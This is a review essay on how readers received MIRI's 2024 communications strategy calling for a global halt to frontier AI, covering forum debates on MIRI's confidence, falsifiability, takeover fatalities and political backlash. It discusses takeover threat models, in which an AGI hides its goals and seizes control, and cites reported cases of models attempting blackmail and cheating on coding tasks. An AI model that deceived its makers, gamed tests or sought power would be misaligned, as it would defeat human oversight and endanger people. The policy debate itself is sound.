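# Reception and criticism of Gretta Duleba's MIRI communications strategy

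## What the strategy said and how readers first responded

On 29 May 2024, Gretta Duleba, then communications manager at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. MIRI is a US nonprofit that had worked for about two decades on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In the post, she announced that MIRI would tell policymakers and the public bluntly that governments must halt the worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day (Duleba, 2024). MIRI's leaders expect humanity to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) before anyone knows how to align it, and they expect this to cause human extinction. Many LessWrong readers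 welcomed the candour. Others thought the message overconfident or not strictly true, or feared that it would cause a backlash and damage more moderate policy work.

### The January 2024 update

The announcement followed from a change of direction that MIRI had explained five months earlier. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

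In the January 2024 update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the board, within nine years. The politics had improved, however. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests, including Bourgon, for their probability of doomsday.

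MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term. She wanted technical arguments, ideally with empirical backing, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in the labs. She thought these were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

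MIRI posted the update on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. EA Forum readers mostly praised the update. One, who had long hoped for the pivot, called it timely and humble. Another admired the humility it must have taken for one of the oldest alignment groups to rank its own research below policy work.

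The doubts there were about MIRI's competence. One commenter asked how MIRI planned to make an international agreement more likely, and how confident it was that a foundational research organisation could influence policy. Even the reader who had hoped for the pivot wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could adapt to outreach. In a harsher reply, a commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and that fewer people would be willing to attempt the technical problem. The update gave some grounds for these doubts, since MIRI's charitable tax status limits the policy programmes it can run, and it relied on allied organisations with more freedom to lobby.

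### Duleba's plan

Duleba's post turned the new priorities into a communications strategy. She wrote that MIRI's objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it was too late. In a footnote, she explained that the shutdown was not meant to be permanent, since MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems someday, once it knows how to do so safely.

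Duleba argued for bluntness because she expected legislative compromise to weaken most AI bills until they no longer worked. She thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they came to believe that building misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, "will kill everyone, including their children". She knew this was far outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, and wrote that MIRI wanted to shatter the window rather than shift it.

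Because the laws Duleba wanted did not seem close to passing, MIRI had a smaller request for the meantime, which she called the "off-switch". MIRI asked labs and governments to set up international controls on computing power, and working procedures for using them, so that they could halt dangerous AI development if they later chose to. This would not commit anyone to a shutdown, so a government that doubts MIRI's forecast could still want the option.

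The strategy's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. She included the general public because elected officials want to please voters. She did not expect to convince a supermajority of credentialed AI experts and did not think it necessary. Technical readers still mattered to her, partly as advocates and partly because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

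She planned to reach these groups with both "rock" content, meaning durable material such as books and websites, and "wave" content, meaning quick responses to the news. Someone might hear of MIRI on a talk show, look up its website or a book, and then follow it on social media. MIRI would start with rock content, and was considering a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to accompany the book.

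She also specified what the team would not do. It would not organise protests, though some staff attended them as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because she thought the most important abilities could not be shown safely, and that by the time a demo was possible it would be too late. It would not try to raise Yudkowsky's profile, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI was looking for another spokesperson.

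### Why she rejected diplomacy

During Duleba's first year at MIRI, several people advised her to be more diplomatic by staying within the Overton window, building credibility, and not losing it by being weird. She thought the advice was kind but declined to follow it. She added that the people who gave it often assumed MIRI's staff were "rubes" who did not know how politics worked. She replied that the staff had considered the options and were "simply telling the truth as we know it".

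She gave three reasons.

- Plenty of other organisations were already building coalitions and trading favours. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private and gave a watered-down version in public, which left the candid end of the spectrum nearly empty.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary political speech and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
- The measures MIRI wanted were so large that only the full message could motivate anyone to take them. She called this probably the most important reason.

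Outsiders can check some of these arguments much more easily than others. Duleba understandably named none of the people who agreed with MIRI in private, so readers had to take her word for it. She cited no polling or message testing on how audiences hear political speech, and commenters soon pressed her on this. The argument from the size of the measures is strongest for readers who already accept that only an enforced worldwide halt would be enough. Someone who thinks partial regulation would remove much of the danger has less reason to accept the drawbacks of bluntness.

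Duleba conceded that the strategy might leave MIRI "discounted or uninvited in the short term", though with its reputation for straight talk intact. She also acknowledged that MIRI was fairly new to communications and policy and was very likely making some mistakes.

### The welcome

On LessWrong, even people who rejected the message approved of its tone. Matthew Barnett, who wrote one of the longest critiques in the thread, began by saying he appreciated how straightforward and honest MIRI was being. Another commenter expressed "a great deal of joy about this approach", and a third thought candour was the role that suited MIRI best.

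The most substantive support came from a commenter who thought that AI policy groups put too much effort into the "say things that will get you points" strategy and too little into true statements that help people understand the problem. The commenter felt that many US policymakers had heard that AI might help someone make a bioweapon but had never heard a clear argument about misalignment or AI takeover. This is one observer's impression, but it fits Duleba's claim that candid communication was lacking.

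A reader who had just returned from a meeting of the UN's AI advisory body thanked MIRI for stretching the Overton window and said that the off-switch was now barely inside it. The body's interim report recommended an emergency response capacity that included off-switches, but the rest of the report assumed that AI would not matter much any time soon. This comment was the closest the thread came to news from the officials Duleba wanted to reach, and it gave more support to the off-switch, the more modest request, than to the shutdown.

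Another supporter wanted MIRI to emphasize more strongly that a halt must apply to governments, militaries and intelligence agencies as well as companies. Duleba confirmed that this was already MIRI's position. The commenter also questioned MIRI's use of nuclear non-proliferation as a model, because existing nuclear powers kept enlarging their arsenals after the 1968 treaty and the total number of weapons fell only as the Cold War ended.

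These responses all came from a forum with long ties to MIRI, so the praise is weak evidence of how a congressional office would react. Effective altruists do not seem to have discussed the May post separately. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page, which lists posts with that tag, includes the January update and an end-of-year update but not Duleba's post, though an untagged copy could exist.

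### What would the extra time be for?

Some sympathetic readers found the plan incomplete. One commenter took the off-switch to mean tracking large computing centres and controlling access to them, and a pause to mean banning training runs bigger than the current record. That was a fair guess, since Yudkowsky's own proposal in TIME centred on large training runs. But AI also improves through better algorithms, which researchers develop mostly in small test runs that such a ban would not cover.

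The commenter thought algorithms were improving at least as fast as the scale of training was growing. If so, a ban that stopped all scaling would at most double the time needed to reach any given level of ability, because algorithms would still supply at least half the combined rate of progress. The commenter asked MIRI what Yudkowsky and Soares hoped would happen in twice the time that would not happen otherwise.

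Duleba replied, speaking only for herself. She argued that the point about algorithms made it more important for powerful people to understand the problem, because they could then adapt the rules as conditions changed. She also acknowledged, "Our policy proposals are an incredible longshot." She added that if the world gained only a little time, it might get some form of human cognitive enhancement working, and the resulting smarter people might make faster progress on alignment.

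A reader objected that a strategy statement should disclose odds like these, since a long shot looks very different from a plan whose author expects at least partial success. Duleba accepted the point, saying that MIRI had been clear about this in January and that perhaps she should have repeated it. She added that "we mostly just expect to die." A separate LessWrong post, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, reads the strategy in much the same way, describing it first as absurd on the surface and then as "the least-doomed strategy in their world model".

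Other commenters tried to answer the algorithm problem. One proposed closing the AI labs, forcing researchers and instructors to leave their jobs (with compensation for lost earnings), and banning the exchange of technical knowledge about machine learning, even in informal conversation. The commenter admitted how awful this would sound. A milder suggestion was that a legal limit on AI capabilities would weaken the commercial incentive to improve algorithms, particularly if such work also lost its social standing. Under either proposal, the halt would have to cover much more than computing power, which would make it harder to enforce.

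Another commenter pointed out that the speed of cognitive enhancement matters relative to the speed of AI, so MIRI could gain as much by accelerating enhancement as by slowing AI down. Readers had already discussed enhancement in January, because a footnote to that month's update reported that Yudkowsky and Soares both thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. Readers asked why, in that case, MIRI was not investing heavily in enhancement. One commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that MIRI probably should not work on it directly when it could encourage others to.

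Commenters disagreed about how long enhancement would take. One on LessWrong estimated decades to generations, through repeated selection of embryos. Another replied that geneticists already knew enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. On the EA Forum, discussion turned to mind uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Sceptics thought the technology was many decades off, and one feared that uploads with superhuman abilities could accidentally destroy humanity. Even the optimistic genetic estimate is hard to reconcile with the little extra time in Duleba's answer, since a child from an edited embryo would need about twenty years to become an alignment researcher.

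### How would the material reach officials?

The commenter who had complained about points-seeking also asked whether the communications team would talk directly to policymakers and national security officials, and whether MIRI would help draft legislation or work out how to verify an international agreement. The same commenter asked how MIRI would get busy officials to read an excellent resource on AI risk if it produced one.

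Duleba referred these to Thiergart, whose technical governance team handled such matters. When pressed about her own team, she distinguished between making good material and delivering it. The team was recruiting test readers from its intended audiences to understand them better. Others would do most of the delivery, while her staff concentrated on reaching intelligent general readers. When the commenter asked again for details of either part, she said she would "prefer not to give you more than I already have".

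There may have been good reasons for discretion, but the refusal left the strategy vaguest about its main audience. The commenter also warned that careful material could go unread, because officials tend to read what bears directly on their work or what someone they respect has sent them, and that MIRI could spend its effort answering the objections of Bay Area rationalists and AI company employees while national security staff were having very different conversations. Duleba replied, "Yup to all of that." According to MIRI's later recap of the year, its staff did attend several conferences where people were discussing policy, including SXSW and the security conference DEF CON.

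## Whether the message was justified and literally true

Readers could welcome MIRI's candour and still think its message was wrong. Some argued that its staff were far more certain of disaster than their arguments justified. Others accepted that AI might take over the world but denied that it would then "kill everyone", and asked why an organisation that prided itself on plain speech kept using that phrase.

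### Barnett's case against MIRI's confidence

In a comment under MIRI's post, Matthew Barnett wrote that he understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development. He put it below 20%. He wrote that MIRI argued informally, through analogies and metaphors, which made its claims hard to answer precisely. He thought technological progress had a good record so far, so he started with a low estimate of the danger and did not think that vague theoretical arguments should raise it much.

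He then set out MIRI's argument as he understood it:

1. Someone builds an AGI that is a single coherent agent, with long-term goals it acquired in training. It can hide those goals and plan to take over the world.
2. It rapidly becomes more capable, perhaps by improving itself, until it can take over at almost no risk.
3. Its goals bear almost no relation to the ones its makers tried to instil, so it cares nothing for human welfare.
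4. It therefore kills everyone.

A former MIRI employee called this a good enough quick summary but objected to how specific it was, since many of the claims could change and the outcome would still be bad. Another commenter understood Soares to be arguing that there are several separate routes to disaster, but could not say what they were. If each of the first three steps had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 73%, still below the figure Barnett ascribed to MIRI. Several independent routes could add up to a higher probability, but readers cannot assess routes that nobody has listed.

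Barnett mainly argued that anyone whose model supports such sweeping claims should be able to use it to make novel predictions about the world before the disaster, so that others can check the model. He knew of no major prediction by MIRI that had come true in 20 years. A harsher commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI, had mocked the neural-network approach that succeeded, and had played down the importance of computing power.

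Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a related point with probability theory. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise confidence in a hypothesis, then not seeing it must lower that confidence. MIRI had apparently grown more confident over the years. Turner argued that if events caused this, other events would have made MIRI less confident, and so the theory "was falsifiable this whole time". He complained that MIRI's sympathisers denied this.

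One reader replied that a mathematician can learn something new without observing anything. Turner agreed and said that he had meant only empirical evidence. Another commenter did list observations, saying that people kept giving invalid reasons for their beliefs about alignment and that their plans had more and more visible flaws. From this, the commenter predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That meets Turner's challenge, but it does little to support a figure of 80%, because someone who expects companies to make AI safe by trial and error would also expect no clear theory.

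### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky usually answered such demands by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts normally get less accurate further into the future. Commenters offered counterexamples. Scientists can say something about the climate in 2100, though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. A person can be sure that the chess engine Stockfish will win without being able to guess any of its moves.

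The best answer to the climate example was that a forecast for 2100 also implies something about 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even without knowing its colour. On this view, MIRI need not predict everything about the coming years, but it should be able to predict something that follows from its theory.

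Barnett conceded that some endpoints are easier to predict, such as chemical reactions settling into equilibrium, but said that chemists have strong evidence for this. He had seen no comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from AGI regardless of how people develop it. He thought the chess analogy left too much out. It assumes that all humans are on one side and all AIs on the other, that only one side can win, and that the AI wants to win. It does not specify whether winning means getting more resources or killing everyone.

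This seems right to me as a limit on the analogies, but it does not rescue Barnett's general rule.

In each example with a predictable endpoint, people can predict it from a known mechanism or a long record of results. MIRI's defenders needed to identify an equally solid basis for predictions about AI, and the examples could not provide one.

One commenter offered a simpler argument. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds do, long before anyone could build a working aircraft. The commenter argued that human intelligence likewise shows that intelligence is physically possible, and that nothing suggests humans have reached its limit. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but denied that this justified a probability of 80%.

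### Whether any evidence could settle it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, thought Barnett was misusing the idea of falsifiability. He asked whether Barnett would make the same criticisms of him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that his views resembled MIRI's but were less extreme.

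After the two had talked in person, Kokotajlo argued that if the theory that AI will kill everyone and the theory that it won't both make the same predictions until it is nearly too late, neither is more falsifiable than the other. He said a person may still prefer the optimistic theory on other grounds, but cannot count the lack of early tests against only one side. A commenter objected that falsifiability need not be symmetrical, since a single appearance would refute "Jesus will not come again" but no finite wait would refute "Jesus will come again". Kokotajlo answered that each day without an appearance is slight evidence against a second coming. By then they were mostly disagreeing about how to define falsifiability.

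He did think it fair to ask whether MIRI's staff avoided bets and specific predictions, as fortune-tellers do. He judged them better on this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worked on AI risk, and he thought that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. He was also annoyed that critics had once denied both of MIRI's claims, that AGI was coming and that it would kill everyone, but many now accepted the first claim and called the second unfalsifiable.

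Two other commenters argued that a lack of proof should not reassure anyone. One said that if nobody can describe a workable solution to a deep problem, probably nobody has one, but a problem can exist and kill people before anyone can demonstrate it rigorously.

The other commenter considered the claim that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it hard enough. Even if this were true, the commenter argued, researchers could not show it in the simple simulated worlds they are able to analyse, because easy safeguards work there, such as a large penalty for each of the few actions that kill a simulated human. Any world complex enough to defeat such safeguards would be too complex for a proof or a safe experiment. The commenter concluded that the missing test should neither lower nor raise one's estimate of the risk. That is a fair answer to anyone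 who treats "unfalsifiable" as meaning "false", but MIRI's high confidence still needs positive arguments.

A lower estimate of the risk would not automatically defeat MIRI's policy, and commenters disagreed as much about what a pause would achieve as about how likely disaster was. One asked Barnett why a risk of nearly 20% was not enough to stop AI research. He replied that he expected AI to save many lives and greatly improve living standards, and that a pause would barely reduce the danger. In his view the main risks would come long after people had gradually handed control to AI, and he put extinction within five years at about 1%. He also thought a global pause might increase the risk, because enforcing it would concentrate so much power. Another commenter thought a five-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only cut the risk from 5% to 4%.

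### The charge renewed in 2025

Barnett returned to the subject with Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), after Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length version of their case. They asked for a theory with testable predictions about earlier systems, and said the book offered parables instead. They did not ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

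The closest thing to evidence that Barnett and colleagues found was a list of six items in the book's online appendix. It included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares thought these cases fitted their theory that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that every item was rare and recognisably human behaviour. They added that millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training data, yet rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

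Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a chatbot's friendly behaviour tells us little about what it would do with more power, because companies train chatbots to imitate people and then to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compared this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

Neither side is quite consistent. If imitation makes good behaviour weak evidence, it also weakens the appendix's list of bad behaviour, since a system could have learned that from people too. And if current behaviour counts against the theory of alien drives, as the essay argues, then the theory does make testable predictions, and the right objection is that those predictions are failing. When a reader shared Barnett and colleagues' essay on the EA Forum, a commenter objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence could count, and said that Yudkowsky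 had anticipated this argument years earlier.

### Would a misaligned AI kill everyone?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a narrower criticism in the thread under MIRI's post. He objected to the claim that an AI takeover would kill literally all humans, though he considers a takeover a terrible outcome and works full time on reducing AI risk.

Greenblatt reasoned that an AI in full control could eventually draw on the resources of a vast region of space. Keeping a reasonable fraction of humans alive and happy would probably take less than a millionth of those resources, so a very weak motive might be enough. The AI might care slightly about humans, much as people who care a little about wildlife set aside some land for it. Or it might spare humans as part of a trade, perhaps with aliens who value human survival. He included "acausal" trade,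 in which parties who cannot communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.

If misaligned AI took full control, he put the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad at 50%. He asked MIRI either to say that such systems would kill "high fractions of humanity", or to defend the stronger claim against the best objections. He did not object to the flat statement if MIRI's leaders thought literal extinction more than 75% likely after a takeover. He doubted that they did, partly because Soares had written that he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity in, say, an alien zoo.

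Greenblatt also suggested saying that AIs might violently take over the world. Duleba thought this sounded like the Terminator films, in which humans can still band together and win, and she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She could imagine a longer document discussing aliens who buy brain scans, but she did not expect audiences to find the idea reassuring, and going into detail did not seem "a useful way to spend weirdness points". She found it implausible that AIs would keep people physically alive, because there would almost certainly be a better way to get whatever the AIs wanted than running "Matrix-like human body farms".

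One commenter objected to both parts of this reply. The commenter said that Duleba's post had rejected advice to preserve credibility by not being weird, yet she was now giving the same advice as a reason to leave something out. The commenter also thought she had answered the wrong argument, since Greenblatt had claimed only that an AI might care about humans enough to spend a tiny share of its wealth on them, not that they would be useful to it.

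Commenters then debated what honesty requires. One suggested standard, "onion honesty", lets a speaker simplify as long as the omissions would not surprise the audience later. The commenter who had challenged Duleba thought this too weak, because a clever advocate could satisfy it while choosing facts to win agreement. That commenter wanted speakers to intend to inform and to give their real reasons. Someone with experience of policymakers replied that the ones they had met would not feel deceived if a speaker left out exotic scenarios, unless the policymakers had specifically asked about them.

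A MIRI colleague of Duleba's agreed with her, but said that MIRI's staff would not be comfortable saying AI would kill everyone if they thought it was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. The colleague would not use such confident language if there were even a 10% chance of a small surviving human future, and considered that outcome far less likely than 10%. If MIRI came to expect survival, the colleague wanted it to change the message, even if that made it less punchy. The colleague added that some people at MIRI were probably less pessimistic and should not be expected to talk this way.

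Greenblatt and the colleague largely agreed about when the phrase would be honest but disagreed about how likely survival was. Someone who sincerely thinks survival is very unlikely is not lying by saying "everyone", but the reply did not show that the estimate was sound. Greenblatt complained that Soares's posts on the subject had avoided the strongest counterarguments, and he warned that MIRI's allies might distance themselves from a claim MIRI would not defend.

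Commenters also disagreed about whether the distinction mattered to ordinary people. Some thought most listeners would regard a few stored brain scans as no better than extinction. Others pointed out that Greenblatt meant an outcome in which survivors might live decent lives, and that the average person would find this much less alarming. Greenblatt thought the distinction made little difference to the case for preventing a takeover, but he wanted the wording fixed because he thought it was false.

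### Should MIRI report what other experts think?

In December 2024, readers argued about confidence again under Mitchell Howe's post about his new communications job at MIRI. One commenter feared that "if we build it we all die" would damage the whole movement's credibility. The commenter said expert estimates of the risk ranged from about 1% to 99%, so the fair summary was that "we collectively just don't know". The commenter argued that this should be alarming enough, since few people would want a company to build something that might kill them while experts were so divided.

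A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI speaks for itself and does not claim to represent a consensus. The employee argued that MIRI's leaders were sure, so they would be dishonest to say "we're really not sure". The commenter answered that "we" meant humanity, and that reporting a range of opinion accurately is as honest as reporting one's own. The employee did say that draft materials cited experts with lower estimates of the risk.

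The two positions are compatible, because MIRI can say both that its leaders are nearly certain and that many experts disagree. Listeners learn more from hearing both than from hearing either alone. The commenter eventually admitted to probably exaggerating MIRI's tone, but still thought its leaders were wrong to be so certain about something so theoretical.

The employee also argued that the slogan "if we build it we all die" does not require alignment to be especially hard, only that companies on the present course will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. This defends the first half of the slogan. Another participant accepted much of the argument but gave only a 25–50% chance that "we all die" is a good description of a takeover by an AI with almost totally alien goals.

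### Later estimates of who would survive

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would not spare humans even a trivial share of its resources. Greenblatt gave his own view at greater length in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published during the debate over the 2025 book. If misaligned AI took over, he now put the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expected around half of all living people to die. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

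Most of the extinction risk in his estimate, about 15 percentage points, came from industrial expansion. An AI that did not care about humans might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Moving people into shelters first would probably delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. He thought AIs were about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to shelter people, but that there was about a 20% chance a small motive would not be enough. The takeover itself added roughly five points, since killing people might help an AI win or keep power. The possibility that an AI would deliberately want to kill humans added about four.

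The strongest objection in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was that having a slight preference for something does not mean spending a small share of resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, and an AI could prefer some other use of that galaxy to saving the Earth.

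Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small fraction of what it has. He pointed out that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The objector thought this natural for humans but a poor guide to AI systems. The argument therefore depends on what values training would produce, which is also the main dispute between Barnett and MIRI.

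The argument about trade also remained unsettled. One commenter suggested that alien buyers might prefer preserved copies of humans to living people. A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that an AI would care even a little about keeping humans, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. During the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%, but he still found it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

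In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, criticised Anthropic and proposed judging a company's candour by whether its average statement, weighted by prominence, adequately informs people who know nothing about the subject. MIRI's critics could apply the same test to MIRI, whose boldest claim is much more visible than its discussions of possible survivors. Bensinger also strongly endorsed Greenblatt's remark that a substantial possibility of most humans being killed "should be jarring". If so, the softer wording that Greenblatt requested in 2024 might have been alarming enough.

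## Whether blunt speech would cause a backlash or hurt moderate policy work

Blunt warnings could be a mistake even if MIRI's leaders are right about the danger. Critics feared that officials would ignore the message, or that it would turn people against AI safety or hurt groups seeking more moderate measures. They often didn't distinguish between these outcomes. An ignored message would mostly waste MIRI's time, but a backlash would harm everyone working on the problem, including people who never agreed to the strategy.

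One commenter under MIRI's post thought outspokenness was generally more virtuous in politics. But Duleba's post had mentioned only the risk of being "discounted or uninvited", which the commenter considered mostly "ineffective" rather than "actively harmful". The commenter wanted MIRI to say how it would limit any harm, or at least that it thought the benefits were greater.

### Would people ignore it?

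The harshest critic in the thread predicted that MIRI would meet the same ridicule as doomsday cults, which the critic called "a dime a dozen." In the critic's view, organisations play the political game because nothing else works, and if there were a shortcut, everyone would already be taking it. The critic advised MIRI to talk about things people already dislike about AI, such as job losses, copyright infringement, impersonation and the flood of low-quality generated content, so that it could form coalitions with people who had never thought about superintelligence.

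Another commenter replied that MIRI's message is more intuitive than a cult's, because few people would feel safe if a more capable alien species visited Earth. The hard part is persuading them that AI will become that capable, which further progress in AI would make easier. The critic countered that many people believe they regularly commune with God, a non-human intelligence they consider benevolent. Someone else remarked that nobody laughs at people who say nuclear war would be doomsday. That is true, but nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before most of those people began campaigning.

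The coalition idea also depends on people recruited over copyright going on to support a halt to AI development. In a comment on Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a former believer in this approach described trying it. The commenter had spent about a year at PauseAI, a grassroots group that campaigns for a pause, and had expected recruits to come round to the extinction argument, as people who turn vegan for environmental reasons often come round to the moral one. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but "literally" nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does. This is one activist's recollection, and the campaigns may simply have been poor, but the critic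 in 2024 had offered no example of the coalition approach working.

When a reader asked why bluntness would work better than the caution that experts recommend, Duleba repeated her point that audiences discount political speech. Someone soon objected that the experts presumably know this too and still advise caution.

One of Duleba's colleagues then argued that looking normal and slowly building political capital suits particular situations. The colleague said that AI risk is counterintuitive and that addressing it seems to require several countries to act faster and more aggressively than they ever have. The colleague asked critics either to explain why caution would be the best option if MIRI's view of the world were correct, or to dispute that view directly.

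The request was reasonable, since political capital is useless if everyone dies before it can be used. But it makes the communications strategy only as sound as the forecast behind it, and many of the critics doubted that forecast most. The colleague also asked which expert the critics had in mind. The person pressing the point had nobody specific to name and described only the type of person who had worked on AI in Washington for a while and encouraged diplomacy. Neither of them offered evidence about how officials respond to blunt speech.

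Soares described a dinner in a 2025 post, written in the months before he and Yudkowsky published their book. He had urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe everyone out and that this could start in as little as three years.

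His other evidence came from asking people to endorse the book. He thought he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials also declined, though some praised the book in private.

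A commenter found this only moderately convincing, because so much depended on how Soares had collected the endorsements, and asked for proper research into which rhetoric works on which audience. Seven people is a tiny sample, and authors tend to approach people they think might say yes. The gap between private and public praise is also a problem for Soares's argument, because an advocate of caution would expect officials to agree with MIRI in private but avoid saying so in public.

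Another commenter thought the effect of blunt speech depended on timing. The commenter had worked on a report, written mostly in 2023, and recalled fierce resistance to printing the word "extinction" or even "AGI". Pushing harder then would have been counterproductive, the commenter said, but by 2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously, and being honest no longer meant being less effective. The commenter gave most of the credit for the change to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

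Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and he suspected that people speaking bluntly had caused much of the later shift. If Shlegeris is right, MIRI would have found much the same audience in 2025 even if it had kept quiet until then.

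### Would it turn people against AI safety?

Another critic, commenting under MIRI's post, thought the AI debate was becoming polarised, like US politics in general, and feared "memetic trench warfare" against supporters of faster AI development. If those supporters persuaded even one government to reject a shutdown, the commenter argued, MIRI's advocacy could do more harm than good. The commenter advised MIRI to focus on raising the minimum level of fear in the population instead of the average, and wanted Bensinger as the main spokesperson because Yudkowsky, and perhaps Soares, seemed more likely to polarise people.

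This objection is stronger against a worldwide shutdown than against most other policies. A law requiring companies to test their models does some good even if only one country passes it. A worldwide halt fails if a single country with enough chips and researchers refuses to join, so MIRI has to avoid provoking strong opposition as well as win support. However, the commenter did not show that blunt language would entrench the opposition, and AI companies would presumably resist a shutdown however politely anyone proposed it.

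Duleba's colleague had said that the usual political advice might not apply to AI risk, partly because the issue was not yet very polarised. The commenter who had asked about experts drew the opposite conclusion, that an unpolarised issue may not stay that way for long and is worth protecting. This commenter expected powerful AI to arrive later than MIRI did, was less pessimistic, and had more faith in forceful government action. For those reasons, the commenter thought increasing the variance of outcomes was probably bad.

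I think this is the main disagreement about backlash, and it has little to do with tone.

Someone who "mostly just expect[s] to die", as Duleba put it, has little to lose from a gamble that could make the politics worse. But if MIRI's gamble failed, it would also hurt people who think governments will probably cope and who therefore have a great deal to lose.

A commenter on Soares's post described two ways AI safety advocates can fail. They can lose the argument by attracting ridicule and powerful enemies, or the argument may never happen because politicians who privately accept their logic are too busy to act on it. Bolder speech makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely, which the commenter thought was a good trade in 2025. Another commenter was warier, saying that Greta Thunberg's "How dare you" speech had an impact in 2019 but would not be possible now, so an Overton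 window that has opened can close again.

Soares accepted that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. He used "courage" to mean plainly naming what one thinks the real problem is, which a person can do politely. In his example, a speaker tells a senator what they believe, adds that the senator need not agree, and offers to cooperate in the meantime where their interests overlap.

Shlegeris agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but objected to Soares's advice to present them as obvious. He argued that if a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. He preferred to signal which claims a listener might reasonably doubt. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend or feign certainty. He wanted people to stop getting sidetracked by disputes over whether the risk was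 25% or 90%, and to start by saying that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

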